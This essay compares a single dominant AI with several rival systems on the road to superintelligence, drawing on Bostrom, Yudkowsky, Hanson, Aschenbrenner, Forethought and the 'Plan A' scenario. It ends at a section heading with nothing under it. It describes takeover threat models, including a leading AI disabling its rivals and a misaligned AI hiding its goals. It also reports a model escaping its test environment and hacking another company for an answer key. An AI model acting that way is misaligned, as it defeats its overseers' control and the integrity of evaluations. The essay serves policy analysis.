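# One dominant AI or several rivals: how the number of systems changes the risk on the way to superhuman AI

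## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence may come to surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking, including AI research. It could get there in two broad ways. A single system might improve itself, or help its developers improve it, until it is far stronger than anything else in the world. Or several systems of similar strength might advance side by side and compete. Researchers have argued for some twenty years about which path is safer for people. Some fear a single system because nobody could correct it if its goals turned out to be bad. Others are more worried about rivals, because they expect developers to neglect safety to keep up and the systems themselves to fight in ways that harm people.

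Some of this disagreement is about facts nobody knows yet, such as how fast AI will improve once AI does most of the improving. Much of it arises because authors use the same words but count different things.

### The main terms

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces stronger AI, which then does the research better. A model that writes the training code for its successor takes part in this loop as much as a program that rewrites itself. The effect on rivalry depends on who gets the benefit. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one agent could gain control of everything, distinguishes AI progress that developers sell as soon as they make it from progress that they keep inside the project. Selling it spreads the gains and favours a world of several powers, while keeping it could let one project get far ahead of the rest.

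Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A lead is how far ahead the front-runner is of the next developer or system, measured in calendar time. The length of each matters mainly relative to the other. A six-month lead is enormous if takeoff lasts a week, because the leader finishes before anyone else begins, but modest if takeoff lasts twenty years.

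A lead also has to be long enough to do something with. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI that prepares an attack on its nearest rival while the rival, once it exists, prepares a defence. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lead + defence time.

If the leader is around 60 days ahead, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence takes about 3, the leader almost certainly wins. If the lead is only 15 days and the attack takes 30, the leader's chance falls to roughly 0.3%. The length of takeoff doesn't affect these results, but only because the model gives both systems the same takeoff time. If the leader's takeoff were quicker than its rival's, its effective lead would grow during takeoff.

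A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in capability large enough that its holder could achieve complete domination if it chose to. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it this way in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), borrowing the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be a singleton. A singleton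 might contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

Bostrom's definition even covers cases with no ruler. A moral code that spread everywhere, and whose followers enforced it on one another, would be a singleton too if it was strict enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from shared restraint but holding back alone is too risky, with arms races as the standard example. "Singleton" covers far more than one dominant AI. In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Singletons Rule OK*, one reader objected that on so broad a definition the world is already a singleton. That goes too far, since no existing code can reliably stop two nuclear powers from fighting.

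### One of what?

In a unipolar outcome, one AI system, or one group controlling it, can shape the future against all opposition. In a multipolar outcome, several AI systems or groups keep enough power that none can overrule the rest. The first difficulty in comparing these outcomes is deciding what counts as a single AI system or group.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count surviving superintelligences, because they expect autonomous, power-seeking systems of that strength to shape the future more or less without human help. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forecast of how advanced AI will shift power between countries, counts states. In one of its scenarios, the nuclear-armed states agree to put all frontier AI development in a single complex of data centres. They inspect one another and eventually build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. The forecast classes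 this as multipolar because no nation can dominate the others. The outcome is unipolar if we count superintelligences, and it would probably also be a singleton in Bostrom's terms.

Estimates of a unipolar outcome can differ widely depending on whether the unit is a nation or an AI. The forecast puts a unipolar outcome at about 17%, a multipolar one at about 25%, and existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered, at about 58%. Every case in which AI takes power from humanity counts as catastrophe, whether one AI rules afterwards or several do. The 17% is therefore the chance that one nation becomes dominant and humanity avoids catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "unipolar" to mean that one AI defeats the others, and they get a chance of at least 92% in a worked example with made-up inputs. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they describe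 different events.

Copies also make it hard to say how many systems there are. A developer can train a model once and then run thousands of copies of it at the same time. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. On that assumption, a world run by a thousand copies of one model is unipolar. The copies would also share any flaw left by training, so they could go wrong together, which is an example of correlated failure.

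However, this is only an assumption. Copies work for different customers under different instructions, and a copy that bargains for the buyer of a house is not obviously on the same side as the copy that bargains for the seller. Experiments are needed to find out whether some deeper shared goal would override those instructions when the stakes were high. Conversely, two models from competing companies might have goals similar enough for them to act together.

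Counting developers gives another answer, and the number at the start is a poor guide to how many powers remain at the end, since one company can win a race among ten. *Paths to singleton* describes the world today as multipolar and says this arrangement may be unstable. It treats the change from several powers to one as irreversible, because a singleton, once established, would have both the motive and the means to stop any equal from arising. A single developer might also fail to become the only power, because spies might steal its model or a government might break up the company.

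Three questions therefore need separate answers. The first is how many developers are racing, meaning that the reward goes to whoever arrives first and each developer gains by trading safety for speed. The second is how many systems hold power afterwards. The third is whether there is a common rule, meaning a limit on speed or risk that binds all the competitors at once. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

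| Imagined case | Developers racing | Systems in power afterwards | Common rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies race and one pulls far ahead | Ten | One | No |
| Ten companies race and stay level | Ten | Several | No |
| Ten companies accept the same speed limit and stay level | Ten, within the limit | Several | Yes |
| States pool all frontier work in one joint project | None | One, answering to several states | Yes |

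Arguments about safety often confuse the risks of the race to build AI with the risks of the world that follows. If competition makes developers careless, that is a reason to want fewer developers or a common rule, but it leaves open whether one system in power would be safer than several. Someone can consistently think that the race is harmful and that the best result is several systems keeping one another in check. Likewise, evidence that rival systems would restrain each other once they exist does not show that the rush to build them is safe.

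### Why a leading system might care about rivals

Much of the literature assumes that a powerful AI would want to stop others from catching up, whatever else it wanted. This assumption rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate ones, such as survival, resources and freedom from interference. Three neighbours who want to open a bakery, sail round the world and put a daughter through medical school all need money and good health, and none would like a stranger to have the power to empty their bank account. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accordingly argued that the danger from AI comes from competition for scarce resources that people need to survive, not from malice. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to relations between AI systems,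 arguing that the first sufficiently powerful system has a motive to disable potential rivals as soon as it can, and that later systems have a motive to prepare for that. How well the theory fits real AI systems is disputed.

### Where the question came from

The idea of runaway improvement in machine intelligence is older than the question of how many machines would take part. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good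 thought that human survival depended on building it early. His argument does not involve competition between several such machines or their owners.

In a 2005 note based on informal remarks from 2002, Bostrom shifted attention to who would be in charge. Bostrom proposed the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and judged it more likely true than not. Most of the evidence was the historical trend towards larger units of organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. A decisive lead in AI was only one of several possible routes to a singleton. Bostrom also acknowledged that some technologies work against one, including cryptography, which makes central control harder.

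The dispute over AI in particular took shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and used Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse, as a test case. Engelbart published a plan for tools that improve tools in 1962, and his team demonstrated videoconferencing, hypertext and email in 1968. Few groups have had such a head start, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed without having become radically more productive,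 even at making tools. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop had been too weak to count because better software did not give the team better brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own intelligence. According to a summary reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expected "a fast, local increase in capability". "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that one system would become far smarter than anything else around. Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. An AI that could double its ability in an hour would do so in less time than one team's usual lead over another, and before others could react. He saw nothing in earlier growth that pointed to such a rate.

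Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the length of their exchange suggests. Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, including information leaks, shared standards and the advantage that past wins give to the next attempt. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added more, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. They debated live in 2011. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it.

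Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone should try to create a singleton. Hanson granted that people might want one if they could choose its kind, but he was wary of the total war that creating it might require. Yudkowsky replied that it was Hanson who had brought up total war, and that a large jump in one system's ability did not imply it. But Hanson's worry did not depend on such a jump, because a project that announced a plan to take over could provoke a serious conflict even in a world where no AI could easily do so.

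Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) tied the number of powers to the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. At intermediate speeds, either could happen. Separately from speed, Bostrom asked whether the front-runner gains a decisive strategic advantage, and whether it then uses that advantage to form a singleton. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build on the book, as does *Paths to singleton*.

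In December 2026 there are several frontier developers, and none dominates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so recursive self-improvement has partly begun, though people still direct much of the work. No rule on the speed of development binds all of these companies.

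## The case for one system or project in the lead

When several developers are close together and no common rule binds them, any of them that stops to check its work may fall behind. The argument for a single leader is that a developer far enough ahead could pause and test without fear of being overtaken. Only its system would have to be aligned. It could then stop later projects that took less care, and the world would avoid wars and races between AIs of similar strength.

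People who favor a single leader have different leaders in mind. Yudkowsky was thinking of a small research team. Others want the United States and its allies in front, or a project that many governments own together. All of these people rely on the leader to know that it is ahead and to use its lead to work on safety. They also have to trust it with whatever power it ends up holding.

### Time to stop and test

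Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to countries in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argued that a "healthy lead" over China would let the US and its allies "cash in" part of it when safety required. For example, they could delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their computing power from making AI stronger to aligning it. A six-month delay would reduce a two-year lead to eighteen months, but would turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. Aschenbrenner thought that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", because the US would fear China too much to stop during its own intelligence explosion.

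A country's lead is not the same as a company's. Being two years ahead of China does little for an American company whose nearest domestic competitor is two months behind. Aschenbrenner wrote in *IV. The Project* that Western labs would have to coordinate before any of them could "spend some of our lead". He expected them to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led project by 2027 or 2028. This was mainly a prediction, but he also thought such a project was the best of several bad options, even though he wasn't confident it would be competent. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts against events up to May 2026, finds no such merger and no coalition of democracies, while the US has loosened its controls on chip exports. Chinese companies are some months behind, so the present lead is also closer to his bad case than to his good one.

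Even a real lead is hard to confirm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that inspectors cannot count AI capability as they count planes or missiles. A lead can also vanish without the leader noticing, because a spy who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) has the whole model. Aschenbrenner imagined officials wondering whether to delay a training run by three months over ambiguous alignment measurements, just as reports came in that China had stolen the weights. Better security at the labs would solve only part of this problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing components could have Chinese sabotage devices hidden in its data centres, and that moving the supply chains home would take years.

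The leader also has to want to stop. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would treat safety as an important goal, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner's own case also contains some tension, because he held that a lead of only months might be militarily decisive, which gives the leader a strong reason to finish quickly. It would make sense for a government to give up six months of its lead only if it were sure that it had many more.

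### One system to align

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one team, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone. He noted that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than bringing about a global political change. He thought unanimous strategies were hopeless because, among enough people, someone will eventually fail to cooperate.

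A local strategy can work if the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. Its builders would then have to get AI right "in one place and one time, not every time everywhere". Yudkowsky acknowledged that they would have to succeed at the first attempt, and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard. He planned for this case because he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, and he was willing to switch to making most AIs safe if no jump came. The chapter is therefore a plan for a world in which one system pulls ahead, and it gives less reason than people sometimes suppose for trying to create that world.

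Whether a single system is easier to get right than several depends on how much damage one misaligned system can do. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 90% chance of being aligned and that failures are independent. A world with one system then has a 90% chance of safety. In a world with five, the chance falls to 59% if a single misaligned system can ruin everything, but rises to 99% if any three aligned systems can contain the other two. Yudkowsky regarded the damage one defector can do as a fact about the technology that nobody can choose. If failures are instead fully correlated, so that all five systems go wrong or none does, the chance of safety is 90% in both cases.

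### Stopping careless projects

Several well-meaning developers can be more dangerous than one, even if none of them is reckless. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of the common good, the step goes ahead more often than it should, because one overly optimistic person is enough. If ten labs each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. If a single lab decided for everyone, the chance would be 10%. However, the remedy Bostrom and colleagues proposed was a principle of conformity that discourages people from acting alone. A common rule among ten labs might therefore reduce the risk as a single leader would.

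Aschenbrenner doubted that rivals could keep to such a rule. Arms control in the 1980s left the US and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a rival could win everything with a secret crash programme. He therefore wanted a strong leader to enforce the rules. His model was nuclear nonproliferation, in which countries got help with peaceful uses of the technology and American military power backed the agreement. With superintelligence, enforcement would include shutting down rogue systems that escaped from careless projects elsewhere.

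Policing the world requires a leader with overwhelming power and is hard to combine with a pause for testing. A project that has paused to test its system doesn't yet trust it. The project can use the system to police the world anyway, or rely on ordinary tools such as sanctions, sabotage and force while its lead shrinks. Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem in proposals for AIs that choose to stop growing at some fixed level. He argued that such AIs make no difference to the outcome unless they are strong enough to defeat unlimited AIs or prevent anyone from building them.

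### A world without rival powers

Bostrom listed problems that a good singleton might prevent but many independent powers might not. They include arms races and a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone could have shared. A model of Hanson's predicts this outcome if no singleton forms. Bostrom also thought that evolution among competing agents could have terrible results, because the traits that survive best aren't necessarily good, and that a singleton could change which traits succeed.

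Bostrom also listed extreme inequality. He feared that one state or small group would gain a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. He noted that this group might then become a singleton itself, and that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This is a good argument for a singleton that people agree on in advance, but it gives little support to letting the winner of a race become one.

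Bostrom also acknowledged the drawback that "all the eggs are in one basket." When a state goes bad today, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and its reformers can copy more successful societies. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to make these remedies possible. A singleton might reduce the danger by keeping many different societies within it, but only if it were already good. Aligning the AI isn't enough to ensure a good singleton, because an obedient system would also serve owners who abused their power.

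### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues make the fullest case against trying to build superintelligence first. They argue that an American attempt could lead to a rival overtaking the US, a war, or an AI that nobody controls.

At most one side can win a race, and the side that starts it may lose. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour don't suggest that it wants to get there before the US. If American officials keep announcing a race, they may create the competitor they fear. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that Aschenbrenner's story makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Aschenbrenner had already predicted that China would make an all-out effort once its leaders understood the stakes. Neither view has strong evidence behind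 it, because public behaviour reveals little about secret plans. Chinese companies are competing close to the frontier whatever the Chinese Communist Party intends.

War could start in several ways. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear state that is falling behind might hand launch decisions to a machine. Since AI power is hard to measure, both sides could enter a fight expecting to win. A state losing the race might also attack before it was too late to stop its rival. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would: officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But the US risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and an intelligence explosion visibly under way in a rival's laboratories could look more threatening. Taiwan,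 which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis to start.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory and reaches a similar worry. In his simplest model, the US and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Repeating a game often encourages cooperation, but here it makes the rivalry worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes. People seem to respond similarly in simulated crises. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses.

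Aschenbrenner acknowledged the danger, writing that incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous". He proposed that the US offer China a deal once it was clear that the US would win. China would accept safety rules in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. The timing is a serious problem, because the offer would come when China knows it will lose and so has the most to gain from an attack.

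The US could also win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built. Building AI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so Rendall and colleagues expect a race to cut the time for alignment research and draw people and money away from it. Secrecy would make public debate and joint research with China harder. Responsible developers might knowingly accept a high risk of losing control because losing to an adversary seemed worse. This is the most damaging part of the objection, because the lead was supposed to give developers time to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner's remaining defence is that if others will race anyway, holding back just puts a less careful developer in front. That defence depends largely on whether China would race without American provocation.

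The triple risk comes from the scramble for sole power, so it would not count against a singleton that states created by agreement.

### Would a joint project do better?

Several current proposals try to keep the advantages of a single project without the race to be first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts with the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. By default, that project's governing board would decide what the AI obeys. If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, the project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and block all rival projects. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one.

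Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this possibility favours a project run by governments instead of a company, and by several governments instead of one, since the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It also favours an initial arrangement that expires on a set date, so that members can design a permanent one later with AI's help. Each country's share of the vote would be fixed, because otherwise a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought holds these views tentatively and doesn't claim they settle whether such a project is a good idea overall.

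The working model for a joint AGI project is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers it to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because the main uses of AGI are likely to be commercial. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a US-led project with a few founding democracies and benefits for countries outside it. The project's temporary monopoly would give members room to slow down. A bolder version would include China, with pooled computing power, shared governance and inspections. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes it in *Import AI 473* (2026) as one option in a RAND strategy paper. RAND instead recommends that the US keep its options open, partly because nobody knows whether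 a decisive advantage is achievable.

How much a joint project helps depends on who is in it. A coalition of democracies would end the race among its members but leave China outside with strong reason to compete. Forethought accepts that the prospect of a world government could push outsiders to steal the model, cut corners on safety or launch strikes. It proposes offering them major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. It is hard to see what would make those assurances credible, because in this scenario the project could soon disarm everyone and would then no longer need their goodwill.

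Forethought favors leaving authoritarian states out partly because the US is unlikely to give up so much power and might go alone if others pushed for global democracy. Forethought also calculates that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people gains eight orders of magnitude, while including the rest of humanity adds only about one more. In a survey across 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These reasons concern how well the project would use its power, and don't address the danger that an excluded nuclear state attacks it.

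Including China would deal with that danger more directly, but members could still cheat. A reply under the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests giving the founders encrypted pieces of the model's weights, so that not every member holds a usable copy. It also argues that membership removes a country's incentive to build its own model. Membership probably only weakens that incentive, because a member that thinks a few months could decide everything still has reason to leave with what it has learned. Rendall and colleagues see the same obstacles that have long troubled plans for international control of atomic energy, including the American Baruch Plan of 1946. States would have to accept intrusive monitoring, and better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case a monopoly would have to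 watch far more than a few data centres.

A shared project could also fail to align its AI. More time helps only if the project's managers use that time well, and government control doesn't guarantee that they will. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a US government takeover of AGI development and identifies seven safety features to reduce the risks.

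Rendall and colleagues put more hope in a smaller kind of cooperation, in which states share what they learn about alignment, even with adversaries. Each state has reason to do this because none gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the US gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods in the same way would help whichever project finished first, and no country would have to give up its own project.

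## The case for several rival systems

A plan built around one leader fails if the leader's AI has bad goals, or if the people who control it do. Supporters of several rival systems want a world that could survive either problem. Other developers would have the expertise to notice a dangerous system, and their own systems might be strong enough to resist it. People could learn from failures, and no person or AI would have unchecked power. This works only if the rivals are different enough that they don't fail together, and if each failure is small enough for the others to contain.

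### Two early versions

In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson mainly predicted that AI projects that traded ideas and components would do better than projects that worked alone, so progress would spread and no project would get far enough ahead to rule the others. A later commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sided with Yudkowsky on this point, because developers mostly train each new system afresh and reuse little earlier work. Ideas have spread anyway, often without their owners' consent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American companies, learning from their models and probably spying on them (80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, July 2026).

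In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler asked how people could use AI systems smarter than themselves without trusting any one of them. In his design, some systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose among the plans, and further systems carry out limited tasks or monitor the work. A deceptive proposal fails if even one critic exposes it. Drexler expected that systems would find it hard to deceive people together if they had different training, opposing tasks and little contact, though others doubt this would hold for very capable systems. He later republished the argument as *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* in AI Prospects and traced the idea to around 1990.

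Drexler's design doesn't need rival companies or countries, because a single company could run all the proposers and critics. Nobody would then check the company, even though its systems would check one another.

### Room for mistakes

As Yudkowsky acknowledged, the builders of a single decisive system have to succeed on the first attempt. With many systems of similar strength, a bad one might do limited harm before people replaced it with a better one. Alignment has roughly worked this way so far. Researchers in 2015 would hardly have known how to start aligning a model like GPT-4, and the methods that make today's chatbots fairly well behaved came from years of trial and error on weaker models. Human societies also cope with a minority of violent people, because no criminal is strong enough to defeat everyone else.

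A single leader can also experiment on weak models, but having several systems adds a chance to survive mistakes made with the strongest ones. However, people can learn only from mistakes they notice, and Kokotajlo warned that a misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its goals until it no longer needs to. If its rivals were trained on similar data with similar methods, they might be hiding the same fault.

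### Checks on human power

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues from history that societies with many centres of power have been more resilient and have done more for people's freedom and well-being, and that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He expects accidents and malicious use in a world of many AIs, as with earlier technologies, but thinks the benefits will outweigh them. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat AI as an exception, because he thinks the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

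Kokotajlo described a real case in which an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to escape its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Naam could reply that people noticed and can learn from it. His historical argument has another limit, because the societies he admires also have courts, police and constitutions. Their record supports having many powers under shared rules, but it is weaker evidence for having rivals without such rules.

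Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson studied a narrower choice in more detail in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They asked whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts, and considered the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end most of the racing between Western developers, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also remove some useful competition. Rival companies have reasons to examine one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer. Hadshar and Davidson thought regulation could limit much of the harmful racing that remained.

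They found the effect on the race with China much harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power might widen the American lead and give the US more time to pause. But a large project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. A project founded to beat China might also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment. This is a serious problem for the single-leader argument, because the project could gain a longer lead but be less willing to use it to pause.

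The effect on security was also unclear. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would be a more tempting target and might face serious attacks sooner. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves. Hadshar and Davidson guessed that a merger would do more to stop minor thieves than to stop China, which has the resources for a major attack and would have a stronger motive to launch one.

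Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and it could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers. Its leaders might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. The project would also work closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent institutions to resist a coup. To reduce these risks, its founders could write limits into its charter and let many companies sell services based on its models. But a government can drop such a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors, and they had seen no convincing way to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

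Their best guess was that centralising is probably bad overall because it concentrates power. They also called the question "very unclear" and said nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. The guess depends partly on how they weigh the dangers against each other. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing, but would still need to show that a merger reduces racing once China has responded.

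Hadshar and Davidson thought that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. They suggested, among other things, keeping several projects but requiring a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a much more capable AI.

### Plan A: many developers under one rule

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious plan of this kind. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040, but does not forecast that this will happen. Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the same scenario. The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It rejects the main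 hope behind a single leader, because it expects the winner of the current race to have little lead and to be unwilling to slow down alone.

In the scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029 to declare their AI chips, stop training new models for about six months and let each other inspect their data centres. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, and most existing ones are in data centres too large to hide. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing chips. They think a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to start an intelligence explosion.

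When training resumes, frontier developers must do their research in public. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, describes data centres whose code and experiments anyone can examine. Outsiders can buy computing time there and test models during development. The model weights stay inside these data centres, protected partly by a limit on outgoing data of about one megabyte per second. Customers use the finished models through separate data centres.

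Other companies can then copy the best methods, and limits on the speed of progress give them time to catch up. Dozens of companies around the world eventually reach the frontier. Publication also gives companies less reason to take risks. For example, an AI might work faster if it reasoned in a form people cannot read. Today each company has a reason to develop such a system before its competitors do. Under Plan A, competitors would see the work immediately and could use it too, so the first company would gain little advantage from making its AI harder to monitor.

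In the scenario, both governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at the level of the best human experts and put huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment. AIs from different companies monitor one another, much as Drexler proposed. The alignment work succeeds and superintelligence follows in 2040, but the governments could have extended the pause if it had failed.

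Computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be faster than the one it had prevented. Plan A therefore gives the US and China the means to destroy each other's new data centres, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Each country's chips would stop working without regular codes from the other. The US would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. The owner would presumably destroy the chips before the rival could take them.

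Plan A would put more developers at the frontier than there are today, but they would race much less. Companies would still compete for customers, though they would no longer gain much by being the first to build a more dangerous system. So having several developers doesn't have to mean racing, at least if governments can enforce a common rule. It is less certain that several powers would remain at the end. In Alexander's account, people give fully aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040, while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. If nobody could overturn that arrangement by force, it might be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

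The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo also cited a chance of about 15% that the plan would end in total catastrophe even if governments adopted it. The plan would require the leading companies to publish some of their most valuable secrets. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, points out that the US would also give up much of its lead over China, and expects a more limited system of outside audits instead. Kokotajlo himself now thinks the US should start by regulating its own companies. He argues that this would slow China too, since Chinese developers copy so much American work.

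### Who gets access, and who decides

Spreading AI widely also gives it to people who want to do harm. One reader replied to Naam by imagining "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Having more defenders helps only if defence can keep up with attack. A company may be able to fix a software flaw before many attackers exploit it, but an engineered disease could spread widely before anyone had a vaccine. Kokotajlo considers misuse by small groups mostly manageable, with biological weapons as the main exception.

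Plan A would let people use frontier models without owning copies. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* opposes publishing frontier weights because users can easily remove the safeguards from a model they possess, and because secret projects could use the weights to start an intelligence explosion. Withholding the weights makes misuse harder, but it sends almost all advanced AI use through data centres that governments can monitor. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that most computing would have no guarantee of privacy when nearly every business and political campaign relied on AI.

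One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be worse with fewer companies and less public oversight. He added that the plan could still work with much more private use, or even without the ban on open weights. That last claim is hard to accept if biological weapons are as dangerous as the planners believe. Another commenter doubted that governments would choose a version of any plan that limited their own power if they could agree on one that didn't. Two governments checking each other might still cooperate against their citizens.

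Another objection in the critique is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. Without better rules for resolving disputes, a country might reasonably refuse to give its rival the power to destroy much of its economy. The Plan A author said the group would welcome a better procedure, but thought that public research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without one.

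### Would several powers last?

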